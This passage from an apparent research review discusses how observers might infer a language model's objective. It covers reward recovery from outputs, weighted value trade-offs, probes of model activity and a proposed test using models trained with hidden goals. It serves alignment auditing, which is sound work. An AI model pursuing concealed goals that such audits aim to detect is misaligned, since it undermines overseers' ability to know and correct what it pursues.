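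Training the smaller model on its recovered reward reduced the rate of toxic outputs from 12.4% to 6.2%, about the same reduction as the original reward produced. But eight different reward functions classified the sentences about equally well. Some mainly penalised toxic sentences, while others mainly rewarded harmless ones. Part of this difference may just be an added constant, which would not matter. A bigger limitation is that the researchers knew to compare toxic sentences with harmless ones, and someone observing a model with an unknown objective would not know to make that comparison.

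In *The Alignment Auditor*, Bou, Patel and colleagues (2025) keep a range of possible reward functions instead of picking one. Each function scores a reply with a weighted sum of fixed features, and new comparisons between replies narrow the range of plausible weights. An observer can use the remaining uncertainty to recognize unusual prompts on which the result shouldn't be trusted. However, a narrow range means only that the data leave little uncertainty about the weights for those features. If the features leave out what the model is pursuing, more data can make the observer confident in the wrong answer.

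A grouping could help an observer choose between rewards that fit a model's outputs equally well. Suppose one model avoids hurting people and another avoids a list of rude words, but their replies are equally polite on every test prompt. If the first model's activity grouped a courteous but cruel remark with insults, and the second's grouped it with harmless remarks, the observer would have a reason to test both models on such remarks. The rewards recovered by Joselowitz and colleagues can't provide this clue, because they use the original model's internal features, not the trained model's. The grouping would still be only a clue, since a model can recognise cruelty without caring about it.

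### Goals that outlast the prompt

Instructions can change a model's inferred objective within a single conversation. In *Cognitive Models Can Reveal Interpretable Value Trade-offs in Language Models*, Murthy, Zhao and colleagues (2025) asked models what to tell someone whose cake deserved, for example, one star out of five. From the phrases the models chose, they estimated how much weight each model gave to being informative, making the listener feel good, and appearing honest or kind. Telling the models to be informative or kind shifted these weights consistently, and more than similar instructions shift the weights estimated for people.

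Some tendencies may last longer. When Murthy and colleagues trained two open-weight models on the same feedback, the choice of starting model seemed to affect the final weights on three aims more than the choice of feedback data or training algorithm did. Their method can weigh only these aims, which they chose in advance, and they acknowledge that others might describe language models better.

Arghal and colleagues found another possible example. When they put a useless key in the grid, their agent picked it up in 17% of runs, and 75% of its non-optimal moves were towards it. They suggest that the model had learned to associate keys with progress, perhaps from text about games. But in the prompt they explained how keys work and stressed that the agent must fetch the key before opening a door. The agent could therefore have gone for the key because of the instructions rather than a lasting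 preference.

An observer could look for lasting goals by changing only the requested task in a given situation. Distinctions between states that disappear probably served the old task. Those that remain could reflect either a lasting goal or general knowledge. To tell which, the observer would have to alter them and check whether the agent's choices change. The observer should also reword each situation, because the Qwen model in the maze study grouped equivalent points differently depending on how the prompt described the maze.

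Probes also need controls, because the goal's position is written in the prompt, and finding it in the model's activity may show only that the model has read the prompt. A powerful probe may also work out the answer itself. Arghal and colleagues checked for this by varying the size of their plan probe, and found that the largest version did no better overall than a smaller one. To test the whole approach directly, researchers could train several models to have different lasting goals, hide those goals from the observer, and check whether grouping the models' states helps the observer identify the goals better than using the outputs alone.
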